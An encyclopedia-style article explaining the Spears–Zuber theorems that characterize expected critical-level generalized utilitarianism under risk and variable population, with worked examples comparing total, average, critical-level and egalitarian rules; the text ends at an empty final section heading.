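# The Spears–Zuber axiomatization of expected total utilitarianism under risk and variable population

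## Ranking uncertain futures in which different numbers of people exist

The Spears–Zuber axiomatization is a set of theorems in welfare economics and population ethics about ranking uncertain futures in which both the number of people and the quality of their lives can vary. It derives one family of rules from a few conditions on that ranking. Each rule ranks futures by the expected sum of individual welfare, where each life counts by how far its welfare exceeds some fixed level. The economists Dean Spears and Stéphane Zuber circulated the result as a working paper, *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population* (2021), and published it in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2023.

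The theorems address an everyday problem. Climate policy changes how many people die early, and public education changes how many children people have. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) point out in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* that such policies therefore affect who will live as well as how well they will live. Thomas (2016) makes the broader claim in *Topics in Population Ethics* that practically everything anyone does has at least a chance of affecting how many people eventually exist, and which ones. Ordinary policy comparisons are based on how each person on a given list fares, but in these cases who is on the list depends on the choice and on luck.

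### People, prospects and non-existence

Lifetime utility, written u, is a number for how well a person's whole life goes. By a common convention, zero is the utility of a neutral life, which is as good for the person as a life without any experiences. An outcome is a list of everyone who ever exists, including past and future people, with each person's lifetime utility. A prospect, or lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

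Spears and Zuber mark non-existence with an asterisk to distinguish it from a utility of zero. The reason, given by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, is that people who never exist have no interests, so it makes no sense to claim that someone gains by coming into existence. The distinction also affects average utility. An outcome with two people at 4 and 0 has the same total as an outcome with one person at 4, but the averages are 2 and 4.

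Spears and Zuber argue by axiomatic characterization. They state conditions (axioms) on the social ranking, for example that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference, and prove that a ranking meets all the conditions if and only if it has a certain mathematical form. The "if" half is usually easy to check, but the "only if" half matters more because it implies that anyone who rejects the resulting rule must also reject at least one axiom.

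### The competing rules

Each rule below assigns a value V to an outcome. The value of a prospect is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. Total utilitarianism adds up the utilities:

V = Σ uᵢ

Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a constant c from each person's utility before adding, so that a new person at exactly c leaves the value unchanged and a new person below c lowers it:

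V = Σ (uᵢ − c)

Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, introduced the general form, in which each utility first passes through an increasing function g:

V = Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(c)]

Expected critical-level generalized utilitarianism (ECLGU), the family of rules that the Spears–Zuber theorems characterize, ranks uncertain futures by the expectation of this value. If g leaves utilities as they are and c is zero, the rule is expected total utilitarianism. If g is concave, gains to the worse off count for more, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. For example, if g is the square root, raising someone's utility from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the value, while raising it from 4 to 7 adds about 0.65. Every rule in the family is additively separable, meaning that each person contributes one term that does not depend on anyone else.

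Average utilitarianism divides the total by the number of people, n:

V = (1/n) Σ uᵢ

The expected equally-distributed equivalent (EEDE) comes from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, and is the egalitarian rival that Spears and Zuber discuss most. In their version it replaces the actual distribution by the equal level that would be just as good:

V = g⁻¹[(1/n) Σ g(uᵢ)]

Suppose one person is at 4, another is at 0, and g is the square root. The mean of the square roots is 1, and squaring that gives 1, so the outcome counts as if both people were at 1, although their average is 2.

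Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe two further types. Variable-value rules multiply average utility by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly towards an upper limit, so they behave like the total rule for small populations and like the average rule for large ones. Rank-discounted rules rank people from worst off to best off and give each successive person a smaller weight.

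The rules rank two hypothetical options differently. Option A has two people at welfare level 4 for certain. Option B has an even chance of one person at level 4 or eight people at level 2.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 8 | 10 | B |
| Critical level, c = 2 | 4 | 1 | A |
| ECLGU with square root, c = 0 | 4 | 6.66 | B |
| Expected average | 4 | 3 | A |
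| EEDE | 4 | 3 | A |

Option B contains 4.5 people in expectation and option A contains two, so raising the critical level c lowers B's value more. A's value is 8 − 2c and B's is 10 − 4.5c, so B is better when c is below 0.8 and A is better when it is above. A square-root transformation raises this threshold to about 1.13 because it narrows the gap between the eight modest lives and the good ones. The average rule and EEDE agree here only because everyone within each outcome is equally well off. Variable-value rules can favor either option, depending on how fast extra lives lose value. Rank-discounted rules can also favor either. If each rank has half the weight of the one before, A is better by 3 to 2, and if each has nine tenths, B is slightly better.

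Disagreements like these also arise in real cases. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga note in *Population ethics with thresholds* that different extensions of utilitarianism to changing populations can lead to very different policy advice.

### The repugnant and sadistic conclusions

The best-known reason for rejecting the total rule is that it implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, other things equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. For example, ten billion people with a utility of 100 each have a total utility of one trillion, so the total rule ranks any population of more than ten trillion people with a utility of 0.1 each above them.

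Blackorby and colleagues prove that transforming utilities before summing them does not avoid the conclusion. It follows for every rule that ranks equal-sized populations by such a sum and counts the addition of any life worth living as an improvement (a condition known as Pareto plus). For example, adding 1,000 people at utility 1 to a population of ten people at 100 is an improvement by Pareto plus. Having all 1,010 people at 2 is better still, because the total rises from 2,000 to 2,020. A population of 1,010 people at 2 is therefore better than one of ten people at 100. The argument does not depend on these particular numbers.

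Blackorby and colleagues respond by rejecting Pareto plus, because they think it appears to credit merely potential people with interests, and they recommend a positive critical level. If that level is c = 2, a life at 1 is worth living, but it is better not to add it. This does not make it good to end such a life early. In their example, one person is at 4 and another is at 1, which gives (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If cutting the second life short would reduce its lifetime utility to 0, the sum would fall to 0, which is worse. If the second person had never existed, the sum would have been 2. Once someone exists, c is subtracted in every option, and only the person's utility can still change.

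A positive critical level implies what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion: adding people whose lives are not worth living can be better than adding people whose lives are. With c = 2, one person in misery at −10 contributes −12, while thirteen people with lives worth living at 1 contribute −13 in total, so the rule ranks adding the miserable person higher. In the strong version, however many miserable lives there are and however bad they are, adding some number of mildly good lives would be worse. Tarsney and Thomas think this is arguably a greater drawback than the repugnant conclusion. The average rule does not avoid such problems, since it can count adding a life not worth living as an improvement if everyone else is even worse off.

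Both sides of this dispute can accept the ECLGU family, since they disagree only about c, which the theorems leave open. Whether implying the repugnant conclusion refutes a rule matters more to the case for the family as a whole. Spears and Zuber are among the 29 signatories of *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a statement in the journal *Utilitas*. The signatories agree that a theory can be adequate without avoiding the conclusion. They add that many plausible principles imply the conclusion, that this is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of a theory may prove decisive. They neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion itself or total utilitarianism, and they disagree about the reasons for their shared claims.

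Some of the signatories distrust intuitions about very large numbers. Others point out that rules supposed to avoid such trade-offs imply similar ones. Suppose 1,000 people exist at −10 whatever happens. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, while adding 10,000 people at 1 raises it to 0, so even the average rule ranks adding the 10,000 barely good lives higher. The statement also carries some weight because its signatories include Fleurbaey, who proposed EEDE, and Geir Asheim, who devised a rank-discounted rule with Zuber. Still, the statement removes one objection to the total rule without supplying an argument for it.

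### Two older routes to an additive rule

Arguments for adding up welfare, rather than averaging it or adjusting it for inequality, existed long before 2021. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived the adding up of welfare from assumptions about risk, for a fixed set of people. He assumed that individuals and society both evaluate prospects by expected utility, and that a prospect is better overall if it is better in expectation for every individual. The second assumption is called ex ante Pareto. In its version for ties, prospects that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall.

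Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the sum comes from. Ann can have a good level a or her worst level, 0, and Bob can have a good level b or 0. Let V(a, b) be the social value when Ann has a and Bob has b, and set V(0, 0) to zero. Now toss a coin in two ways. In the first prospect, heads gives both of them their good level and tails gives both the worst. In the second, heads gives only Ann her good level and tails gives only Bob his. Each person faces exactly the same gamble in both prospects, so by ex ante Pareto the two are equally good. Written out, ½V(a, b) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b), and therefore

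V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b)

If Bob's level is held fixed, society's ranking must match Ann's, so V(a, 0) is her utility times some weight. The same is true for Bob.

The standard objection to Harsanyi's theorem, as the philosopher John Broome calls it, is that Harsanyi's utilities are constructed from rankings of gambles and need not measure well-being. The economist Amartya Sen pressed this objection. If utility is the square root of well-being, then two people at well-being 5 are better than one at 10 and one at 0, although total well-being is the same, and the theorem leads to prioritarianism. This is damaging for classical utilitarianism but much less so for ECLGU, where the function g allows utility to differ from well-being.

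The egalitarian objection is more fundamental because it concerns the coin toss itself. Spears and Zuber use an example of Fleurbaey's that compares two prospects for two people. In the first, both get 1 or both get 0, with equal chances. In the second, one gets 1 and the other gets 0, with equal chances of who gets which. Each person faces the same gamble in both prospects, but the second guarantees inequality, so an egalitarian may well regard it as worse. EEDE with a square root gives 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

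The other route, Blackorby and Donaldson's, involves no risk. Under its central axiom, existence independence, removing people who have the same utilities in both of two outcomes does not change which is better. For populations of equal size, this kind of independence (with continuity and some standard conditions) implies that outcomes are ranked by a sum of transformed utilities. The axiom also makes the critical level the same for every population. If adding a person at utility c to one population makes the outcome neither better nor worse, the same is true when any second population also exists, and remains true when the first population is then removed. Populations of different sizes can therefore be compared by adding people at c to the smaller one until the numbers match, then comparing the sums.

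The average rule fails the axiom. One person at 4 has a higher average than two people at 3, but if ten more people exist at 0 in either case, the averages are about 0.36 and 0.5 and the order reverses. Critics of the average rule find this absurd, since it makes the value of new lives depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The argument for independence is probably strongest when it concerns the dead, and in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) proposed an axiom that requires independence only of the utilities of people who have already died. The standard objection again comes from egalitarians. Whether a new person adds to inequality depends on how everyone else is doing, so someone who cares about inequality has no reason to accept that other people's utilities are irrelevant.

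Bossert, Donaldson and Blackorby (1998), in *Uncertainty and critical-level population principles*, combined the two lines of work and defined ECLGU. Independence for certain outcomes and expected utility for society together imply only that the value of an outcome is φ(Σ[g(uᵢ) − g(c)]) for some increasing function φ. If φ is curved, society is averse to risk in this total or seeks it. Accepting Harsanyi's coin toss would force φ to be linear, but an egalitarian rejects it. Spears and Zuber therefore looked for new axioms that apply only when risk and population size vary together, and their first theorem derives ECLGU without assuming either ex ante Pareto or existence independence.

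## The three Spears–Zuber theorems and their axioms

Each of the three theorems adds one or two axioms to the same five basic ones and shows that ECLGU is the only family of rules that satisfies them all. The average rule and EEDE also satisfy the five basic axioms, so it is the added axioms that exclude them, and most of the dispute is about those additions.

### The five basic axioms

Spears and Zuber apply the first three axioms only to outcomes that are certain and have equally many people.

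- Strong Pareto: if the same people exist in two outcomes and everyone is at least as well off in the first, the first is at least as good. If someone is also better off in the first, it is better.
- Anonymity: two outcomes with the same list of utilities are equally good, whoever has which utility.
- Continuity: for a given population, if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change in people's utilities.
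- Social expected utility: every outcome has a value V, and one prospect is at least as good as another if and only if its expected V is at least as high.
- Minimal existence of a critical level: there is at least one outcome, and one utility level, such that adding a person at that level makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

Spears and Zuber prefer to interpret a population as everyone who ever exists, and on that interpretation Anonymity forbids giving people less weight because they live later. The last axiom is very weak, since a single case is enough to satisfy it. It excludes only views on which adding a person always improves an outcome, or always worsens it, no matter how good or bad that person's life is. Social expected utility is the most demanding of the five axioms, and Gustafsson and colleagues later derived it from weaker conditions.

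Together the axioms imply that the value of an outcome depends only on how many people exist and on the level of utility that, if they all had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. The axioms leave open how inequality lowers that level and how the two numbers combine.

### Theorem 1: better lives should have the better chances

The first theorem adds one axiom, No leveling down for probabilistic lives, to the five basic axioms. It applies when each person's utility is certain if they exist, and two prospects differ only in how they divide a fixed total chance of existing between two possible people, one of whom would have a better life than the other. The axiom requires that the prospect giving the person with the better life a greater chance of existing than the other prospect does is better. By Theorem 1, a ranking satisfies all six axioms if and only if it belongs to the ECLGU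 family.

The axiom conflicts with EEDE because it does not depend on who would exist together with whom. Consider five possible people and two prospects, p and q, that each depend on a coin toss.

| Possible person | Utility if the person exists | Chance in p | Chance in q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | ½ | ½ |
| B | 9 | ½ | ½ |
| C | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| D | 2.25 | ½ | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | ½ |

In p, heads brings A and C into existence, giving {9, 1}, and tails brings B and D, giving {9, 2.25}. In q, heads brings A and B, giving {9, 9}, and tails brings C and E, giving {1, 1}. Two people exist whatever happens. A, B and C each have a half chance of existing in both prospects. The remaining person is D in p and E in q, also with a half chance. D's life would be better than E's (2.25 rather than 1), so p is better by the axiom.

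Every ECLGU rule also ranks p above q. The critical level cancels out because there are always two people, and p's expected value is higher by half of g(2.25) − g(1), which is positive for any increasing g. EEDE with a square root ranks q higher. Under this rule, {9, 1} is equivalent to both people being at 4, and {9, 2.25} is equivalent to both being at about 5.06, so p's expected value is about 4.53. In each outcome of q, both people are equally well off, so q's expected value is the average of 9 and 1, which is 5.

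Spears and Zuber regard verdicts like this as a new form of leveling down. The leveling-down objection, which they credit to Parfit, is that some versions of egalitarianism favor making people worse off merely to reduce inequality. Here, the only change in anyone's chances is that a life at 1 replaces a life at 2.25, and EEDE ranks this as an improvement because the lives now fall into equal pairs. EEDE would keep ranking q higher until D's utility reached about 3.6.

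An egalitarian can defend q because prospect p guarantees that one person will be far worse off than the other, while q guarantees that the two will be equal. Fleurbaey's case for EEDE, in *Assessing risky social situations* (2010), also appeals to what the social evaluator knows. In his coin example, where one of two people gets 1 and the other gets 0, neither person knows who will win. But the evaluator already knows the final pattern, because heads and tails differ only in who gets which amount. On this view, the evaluator should judge that pattern and need not defer to how each person would view the gamble. Likewise, someone who knew the result of p would see serious inequality whichever way the coin landed.

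The leveling-down objection is also weaker here than usual. EEDE satisfies Strong Pareto, so lowering the utility of someone who exists either way never counts as an improvement under it. D is not worse off in q, because D does not exist there. Still, replacing a possible life with a worse one counts against q, and a supporter of q has to hold that equality between people who coexist outweighs this. The axiom rules that position out from the start, so it is more likely to persuade people who have no settled view about such cases than people who already accept the egalitarian one.

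The average rule ranks p above q (about 5.31 against 5), but it violates the axiom when population size varies. Suppose one prospect has an even chance of {10, 1} or {0, 0}, and another has an even chance of {10} or {0, 0, 0}. Both give the same chances of one person at 10 and two people at 0. The first also gives a half-chance of someone at 1, where the second gives a half-chance of someone at 0, so the axiom ranks the first higher. The average rule ranks the second higher, with an expected average of 5 against 2.75, because the person at 1 lowers the average in the good outcome while the extra person at 0 leaves the average in the bad outcome unchanged.

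### Why Theorem 1 holds

The proof in Spears and Zuber's published article begins by showing that, if each person's chance of existing stays the same, it makes no difference which groups exist together. It compares two prospects involving two separate groups, u and v, and one other person, w. In the first, u and v exist together with probability one third, and w exists alone with probability two thirds. The second has three equally likely outcomes: u alone, v together with w, and w alone. In both prospects, everyone in u and v has a one-third chance of existing, and w has a two-thirds chance.

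Suppose the first prospect were better. Now change the second by moving a tiny probability from w to a replacement who would have a slightly better life. If the probability is small enough, the gain is too small to close the gap, so the first prospect is still better. But the new axiom compares these two prospects directly. They differ only in that some chance of existence has moved to a better life, so the changed prospect must be better than the first, which is a contradiction. A slightly worse-off replacement shows in the same way that the second prospect cannot be better either. The two are therefore equally good. Writing uv for both groups together and applying expected utility,

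⅓V(uv) + ⅔V(w) = ⅓V(u) + ⅓V(vw) + ⅓V(w)

which simplifies to

V(uv) − V(u) = V(vw) − V(w)

Adding group v is thus worth the same whether u or w is already there. This implies existence independence for riskless outcomes, which is an axiom in the older approach without risk. The 1998 result of Bossert, Donaldson and Blackorby then applies, so V = φ(Σ[g(uᵢ) − g(c)]) for some continuous increasing φ with φ(0) = 0.

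The last step removes the curvature of φ. Put w at the critical level c, so that w adds nothing to any sum, and let a and b be the sums for u and v. The same equation becomes

φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

It holds for all numbers a and b, because adding enough people above or below c can produce any sum. It implies that doubling a doubles φ(a), halving a halves φ(a), and so on for every fraction. Continuity extends this to all other multiples, so φ(a) = αa, and α is positive because φ is increasing. Multiplying every value by a positive constant doesn't change any ranking, so α can be dropped, which gives ECLGU.

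The 2021 working paper proves the same step using an empty world, in which nobody exists. It compares two lotteries. The first gives a one-third chance that u, v and w all exist together and a two-thirds chance that nobody exists. The second gives each of the three an equal chance of existing alone. The published article excludes empty populations for simplicity but notes that they could be included by assigning them a value of zero.

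This change matters for the examples as well as the proof. The working paper illustrates leveling down with two prospects, each with four equally likely states. The outcomes are {2}, {2, 1}, nobody and {1} in the first prospect, and {2}, {1}, {1} and {1} in the second. EEDE with a square root ranks the second higher, and Spears and Zuber attribute this to the inequality in {2, 1}. However, if the empty world counts as zero, the EEDE values are about 1.11 and 1.25. The expected average, which ignores inequality, also ranks the second prospect higher, by 1.25 to 1.125. Inequality therefore accounts for only about 0.01 of the gap in EEDE, and almost all the rest comes from the empty world.

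The published article avoids this difficulty by comparing prospects with the same population sizes in all the examples that separate the two rules. It also widens the definition of EEDE. The working paper uses only the equal level, which makes EEDE insensitive to population size, while the article adds a critical level c and a factor nᵃ, where n is the number of people. The rule behaves like an average when a = 0 and like a total when a = 1, and other values of a give variable-value versions. The egalitarian in these examples therefore need not be indifferent to how many people exist. The extra terms do not affect the comparison of p and q, because every outcome has two people.

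### Theorem 2: people whose lives are certain, and gambles on numbers

The second theorem replaces the leveling-down axiom with two others. Under one of them, existence independence of the sure, adding the same people to both of two prospects does not change which is better if those people are certain to exist and their utilities are also certain. Given Anonymity, which treats all names and dates alike, this axiom is equivalent to Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert's axiom about people who have already died.

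EEDE fails this condition. If we add ten people who are certain to live at 4 to both p and q, the value of p becomes about 4.08 and that of q about 4.03, so the ranking reverses even though the coin does not affect the ten newcomers. They make both outcomes of q unequal, which removes most of its advantage.

Spears and Zuber point out that Fleurbaey's argument from information does not justify such a reversal. People whose lives are certain do not increase the evaluator's informational advantage over individuals. EEDE can also violate independence when there is no risk and only the number of people differs, so that everyone has the same information. The egalitarian therefore has to rely on the badness of inequality itself. This position is coherent, but harder to present as a correction of individuals' ignorance.

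Independence of the sure does not single out ECLGU, because multiplicative rules satisfy it as well:

V = Π g(uᵢ)

Here g is positive and equals 1 at the critical level. Adding people whose lives are certain multiplies the expected value of both prospects by the same positive number, so their ranking stays the same. The theorem's proof shows that, given the basic axioms, independence leaves only two possibilities for φ: a linear function, or an exponential one, which turns the sum into a product.

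The theorem's other axiom, Social risk neutrality in population size for perfect equality, excludes the products. In the working paper's example, 10 billion lives for certain are as good as an even chance of 5 billion or 15 billion, if everyone has the same utility in every case. Formally, given an existing group and two possible additions to it, all at the same utility, an even chance of adding both or neither is as good as an even chance of adding just one or just the other.

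Multiplicative rules violate this. Suppose each life at some utility doubles the value of an outcome. Two lives are then worth 4, while an even chance of one or three is worth (2 + 8)/2 = 5, so the gamble is better. The gamble is worse under a negative exponential rule, where the value is minus a product in which each life contributes a factor of one half. Two lives are then worth −0.25 and the gamble about −0.31. Such a rule is averse to risk in population size, which affects how it ranks catastrophes.

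Risk neutrality on its own is also too weak, because it applies only when everyone is equally well off. The average rule and the working paper's EEDE give an equal population the same value whatever its size, so they are trivially neutral about gambles on its size. The two axioms thus exclude different rivals:

| Rule | Existence independence of the sure | Risk neutrality in population size |
|---|---|---|
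| ECLGU | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Multiplicative | Satisfies | Violates |
| Expected average | Violates | Satisfies |
| EEDE (2021 definition) | Violates | Satisfies |
| Variable-value | Violates | Violates |

The proof combines them easily. Risk neutrality implies that, when everyone is at the same utility level, each person after the first adds the same value, so value is linear in the number of people. An exponential function of that number is not linear unless everyone is at the critical level, so φ must be linear rather than exponential.

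Spears and Zuber note in the published article that a stronger neutrality axiom would make independence unnecessary. The stronger axiom would apply even when different people have different utilities, provided that each person's utility is certain if they exist. EEDE would fail it, however, so the theorem would no longer rely on a neutrality axiom that rival views share. The average rule and some forms of EEDE already satisfy the weaker version, which leaves independence as the contested axiom.

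### Theorem 3: a broader version of Harsanyi's route

The third theorem is closest to Harsanyi, but some ECLGU rules violate his ex ante Pareto principle when it is applied to lifetime utilities. For example, a rule that takes the square root of lifetime utility ranks a certain utility of 4 above an even chance of 9 or 0, although the gamble has the higher expected utility, 4.5.

Spears and Zuber therefore use a more general condition, Individual dominance, for prospects in which the same people exist for certain. Each person's part of a prospect can be treated as a one-person prospect, in which that person faces the same risks but no one else exists. If, for every person, the social ranking places the one-person prospect from A above the one from B, then A is better than B overall. The axiom uses only the social ranking of one-person prospects, so it does not assume that individuals maximize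 expected utility or that their attitudes to risk determine g.

EEDE with a square root still fails this axiom. If both utilities in the unequal prospect of Fleurbaey's coin example rise by 0.1, each person faces an even chance of 1.1 or 0.1, which is better than an even chance of 1 or 0. But EEDE values the improved prospect at about 0.47, less than the 0.5 it assigns to the equal prospect. The ex-post egalitarian's objection to Harsanyi therefore applies to this axiom too.

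Individual dominance and the basic axioms imply that the value of an outcome with n people has the form

V = F(n) Σ g(uᵢ) + G(n)

where F(n) is positive. For any fixed population size, this is a sum of transformed utilities. Across sizes, almost everything remains open. If F(n) = 1/n, G(n) = 0 and g leaves utilities unchanged, for example, the formula is the average rule. Risk neutrality in population size would not close the gap, because a mixture of the average and total rules satisfies it as well.

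Theorem 3 closes it with a constant critical level, which requires that adding a person at one particular utility c never makes any certain outcome better or worse. Under the average rule, the level at which a newcomer makes no difference is the existing average, so it varies with the population. To see what constancy implies, add one person at c to n people who are all at x:

F(n) · n · g(x) + G(n) = F(n+1) · [n · g(x) + g(c)] + G(n+1)

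This must hold for every x, so F(n+1) = F(n). The weight on the sum is then the same for all population sizes, and each additional person lowers G by that weight times g(c). Collecting the terms gives Σ[g(uᵢ) − g(c)] again, up to a positive multiple and a constant.

A constant critical level may seem a strong assumption, and Spears and Zuber offer an alternative axiom that implies it. Under this axiom, if adding a person whose utility is certain improves a prospect, it must still be an improvement when the possible outcomes for everyone else stay the same but their probabilities change, provided none falls to zero. By the last basic axiom, there is some outcome to which adding a person at utility c makes no difference, so adding someone slightly above c improves it. Adding that person is still an improvement if there is a small chance of any other outcome instead. By the alternative axiom,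 it must remain an improvement when that other outcome is almost certain, so it cannot make that outcome worse. The same reasoning with someone slightly below c shows that c is also the critical level for the other outcome.

### What the theorems leave open

None of the three theorems determines g. The axioms do not require g to be concave, so they allow rules that give extra weight to gains by the better off as well as prioritarian rules. They also leave open whether g reflects people's own attitudes to risk or a separate ethical judgment. The theorems do not determine the critical level c either, and Spears and Zuber make no assumption about which utility marks a neutral life.

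Spears and Zuber also let readers decide whether the theorems count for or against ECLGU. In the working paper, they mention two possible drawbacks. ECLGU rules out aversion to risk about large changes in the mere size of the human population, and it ignores how new people affect inequality. They write that the paper provides new arguments against generalized utilitarianism for readers who share the egalitarian verdicts in the examples.

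## A later theorem that derives expected value from dominance

All three theorems assume that society ranks uncertain prospects by expected value. This assumption is inconsistent with some theories of rational choice, which give worse states more weight than their probability. Gustafsson and colleagues therefore derive expected value from six axioms that characterize the same ECLGU family. None of the axioms refers to expected utility or requires all uncertain prospects to be comparable. The theorem appeared in an IZA Institute of Labor Economics discussion paper in October 2023 and does not seem to have been published in a journal.

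### The six axioms

The theorem assumes a finite number of equally likely states, like the faces of a die. A supplement extends it to other rational probabilities by splitting likelier events into equally likely parts, so that an event with probability two thirds counts as two states out of three.

Four of the axioms concern only certain outcomes. Anonymity and Continuity are the same as before. Completeness for sure prospects requires any two certain outcomes to be comparable, even if they contain different numbers of people. Critical level for egalitarian expansion requires that there is some utility level c such that, if everyone is at c, adding another person at c makes the outcome neither better nor worse. The average rule also satisfies this last axiom.

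The fifth axiom is Social statewise dominance. If one prospect's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state, the first prospect is at least as good overall, and if its outcome is also better in some state, it is better overall. This is much weaker than expected utility. For example, a society that gives the worse of two equally likely states twice the weight of the better one satisfies the axiom but does not rank prospects by expected value.

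Together with Anonymity, statewise dominance excludes the view that fairness can make a lottery better than choosing who benefits. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob gets a good life, and only one of them can have it. However the coin lands, Anonymity implies that the outcome is as good as giving the good life to Ann. By statewise dominance, the toss is then no better than choosing Ann outright. People who think the toss is better because it is fairer must reject one of the two axioms, though they would also have to reject either Anonymity or the older assumption of expected utility. Statewise dominance can also cause problems for population ethics more broadly. In *Population ethics under risk*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025) use it to extend impossibility theorems from cases where the population is certain to cases where it is uncertain.

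### The key axiom: better chances for people who are sure to exist

The sixth axiom, Correlated stochastic dominance for sure individuals, does most of the work. One prospect stochastically dominates another for a person if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every utility level. The axiom applies to two prospects under three conditions:

1. In each state, the same people exist under both prospects.
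2. Anyone who exists in only some states has one fixed utility whenever they exist, and it is the same under both prospects.
3. The states of the first prospect can be reordered so that everyone who is sure to exist does at least as well in every state as under the second prospect. A single reordering must work for all of these people.

The first prospect is then at least as good, and it is better if someone who is sure to exist does better in some state.

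Under the first condition, the same people exist in each state under both prospects, so the axiom doesn't require judging whether existing is better or worse for anyone than not existing. Only the critical-level and completeness axioms involve comparing populations of different sizes.

Gustafsson and colleagues illustrate the axiom with two prospects, here called X and Y, that each have two equally likely states.

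| State | Ann in X | Bob in X | Ann in Y | Bob in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | does not exist | 7 | does not exist | 1 |

Ann exists in the same state at the same utility either way. Bob is sure to exist, and he has an even chance of 1 or 7 in X and of 1 or 9 in Y. Y is therefore better for Bob and changes nothing for Ann, so the axiom ranks it higher. Every ECLGU rule agrees, since Y's expected value is higher by half of g(9) − g(7). Several other rules favor X:

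| Rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Expected average | 4 | 3 |
| EEDE with square root | 4 | 2.5 |
| Expected utility of the worst-off person | 4 | 1 |
| Total in the worst state | 2 | 1 |

The average rule favors X because Bob is alone in his good state in X, so his 7 counts in full, while in Y his 9 is averaged with Ann's 1. All the utilities are positive, so the objection does not depend on the utility level of a neutral life or on whether some lives are not worth living. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber's earlier draft, *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, includes rank-discounted rules among those that favor X, but they do so only if each rank has less than three quarters of the weight of the one before.

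Egalitarians have a better reply than supporters of the average rule, which ignores inequality. Egalitarians can accept that Y is better for Bob but object that it makes him much better off than Ann in state 1. The draft acknowledges the view that equality can justify giving Bob worse chances.

### Myerson's example and the egalitarian verdict

The word "correlated" in the axiom's name refers to the single reordering in the third condition. Gustafsson and colleagues included this requirement to avoid a direct conflict with egalitarians over Fleurbaey's coin example. Gustafsson and colleagues trace the example to the economist Roger Myerson (1981). In it, Ann and Bob face the same chances in two prospects. In the equal prospect, both get 1 or both get 0. In the unequal prospect, one person gets 1 and the other gets 0.

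Turning one prospect into the other by reordering states requires swapping Bob's two states while leaving Ann's in place. The axiom does not allow reordering states separately for each person, so it does not settle how the two prospects compare. The authors also prove a theorem for a fixed population, but it needs a stronger axiom that allows separate reorderings and so makes the two prospects equally good.

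Combining the axiom with others rules out the egalitarian verdict. The theorem implies that the two prospects are equally good, because they have the same expected sum for every g. Three of the axioms are enough to show this if we introduce two more people, Carol and Dan.

| Step | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prospect | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Carol and Dan take Ann's place | Carol 1, Bob 1 | Dan 0, Bob 0 |
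| Bob's states change places | Carol 1, Bob 0 | Dan 0, Bob 1 |
| Ann returns | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

The first and last changes only replace one person with another at the same utility, so Anonymity and statewise dominance imply that they make no difference. In the middle step, Bob is the only person who is sure to exist, and the sixth axiom lets us swap his states. The last row is the unequal prospect.

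Egalitarians who accept Anonymity and statewise dominance must therefore reject the sixth axiom, even though it does not refer to their example. The correlated wording makes the axiom logically weaker, but this helps them little once people can exist in some states and not in others. Giving up Anonymity would not help much either. The authors show that Compensation can replace it, a condition under which a change in one person's utility can always offset changes in everyone else's. The result is still an expected sum, with a separate function g for each person, and it ranks Myerson's two prospects equally.

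### How expected value follows

The proof first shows that unaffected people never change which of two certain outcomes is better. Let a and b be two possible sets of utilities for the same group of people, and let w and z be two groups of unaffected people. Suppose that a is at least as good as b when w also exists, but worse than b when z exists instead. Now consider three prospects.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 |
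|---|---|---|
| First | a with w | a with z |
| Second | b with w | a with z |
| Third | a with w | b with z |

By statewise dominance, the first prospect is at least as good as the second, and the third is better than the first, so the third is better than the second. But the people in the group are sure to exist, and the second and third prospects give them the same two possibilities, a and b, in opposite states. The bystanders are unaffected, so the sixth axiom implies that these two prospects are equally good, which is a contradiction.

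Similar exchanges show that c is the critical level for every population, not only for those in which everyone is at c. Independence and a constant critical level then imply, as in the older approach without risk, that riskless outcomes are ranked by Σ[g(uᵢ) − g(c)].

The remaining step goes from certain outcomes to prospects by moving everyone's welfare into a single state. For example, let c be 2, and take a prospect in which two people have welfare 5 and 3 in state 1 and two other people have welfare 4 and 6 in state 2.

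| Step | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prospect | 5, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Two people at c join state 1 | 5, 3, 2, 2 | 4, 6 |
| Those two people's states change places | 5, 3, 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Adding the two people who exist in state 2 to state 1 as well, at the critical level c, does not change the value of state 1. They now exist in both states, so by the sixth axiom their levels in the two states can be swapped. Everyone in state 2 is then at c, so that state has a value of zero, and the value of state 1 is the sum of the two states' original values.

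Any prospect can be converted in this way without becoming better or worse, so comparing two prospects means comparing their sums across all states. Dividing each sum by the number of states gives the expected value, and every pair of uncertain prospects turns out to be comparable.

### What the axiom asks of a society averse to risk

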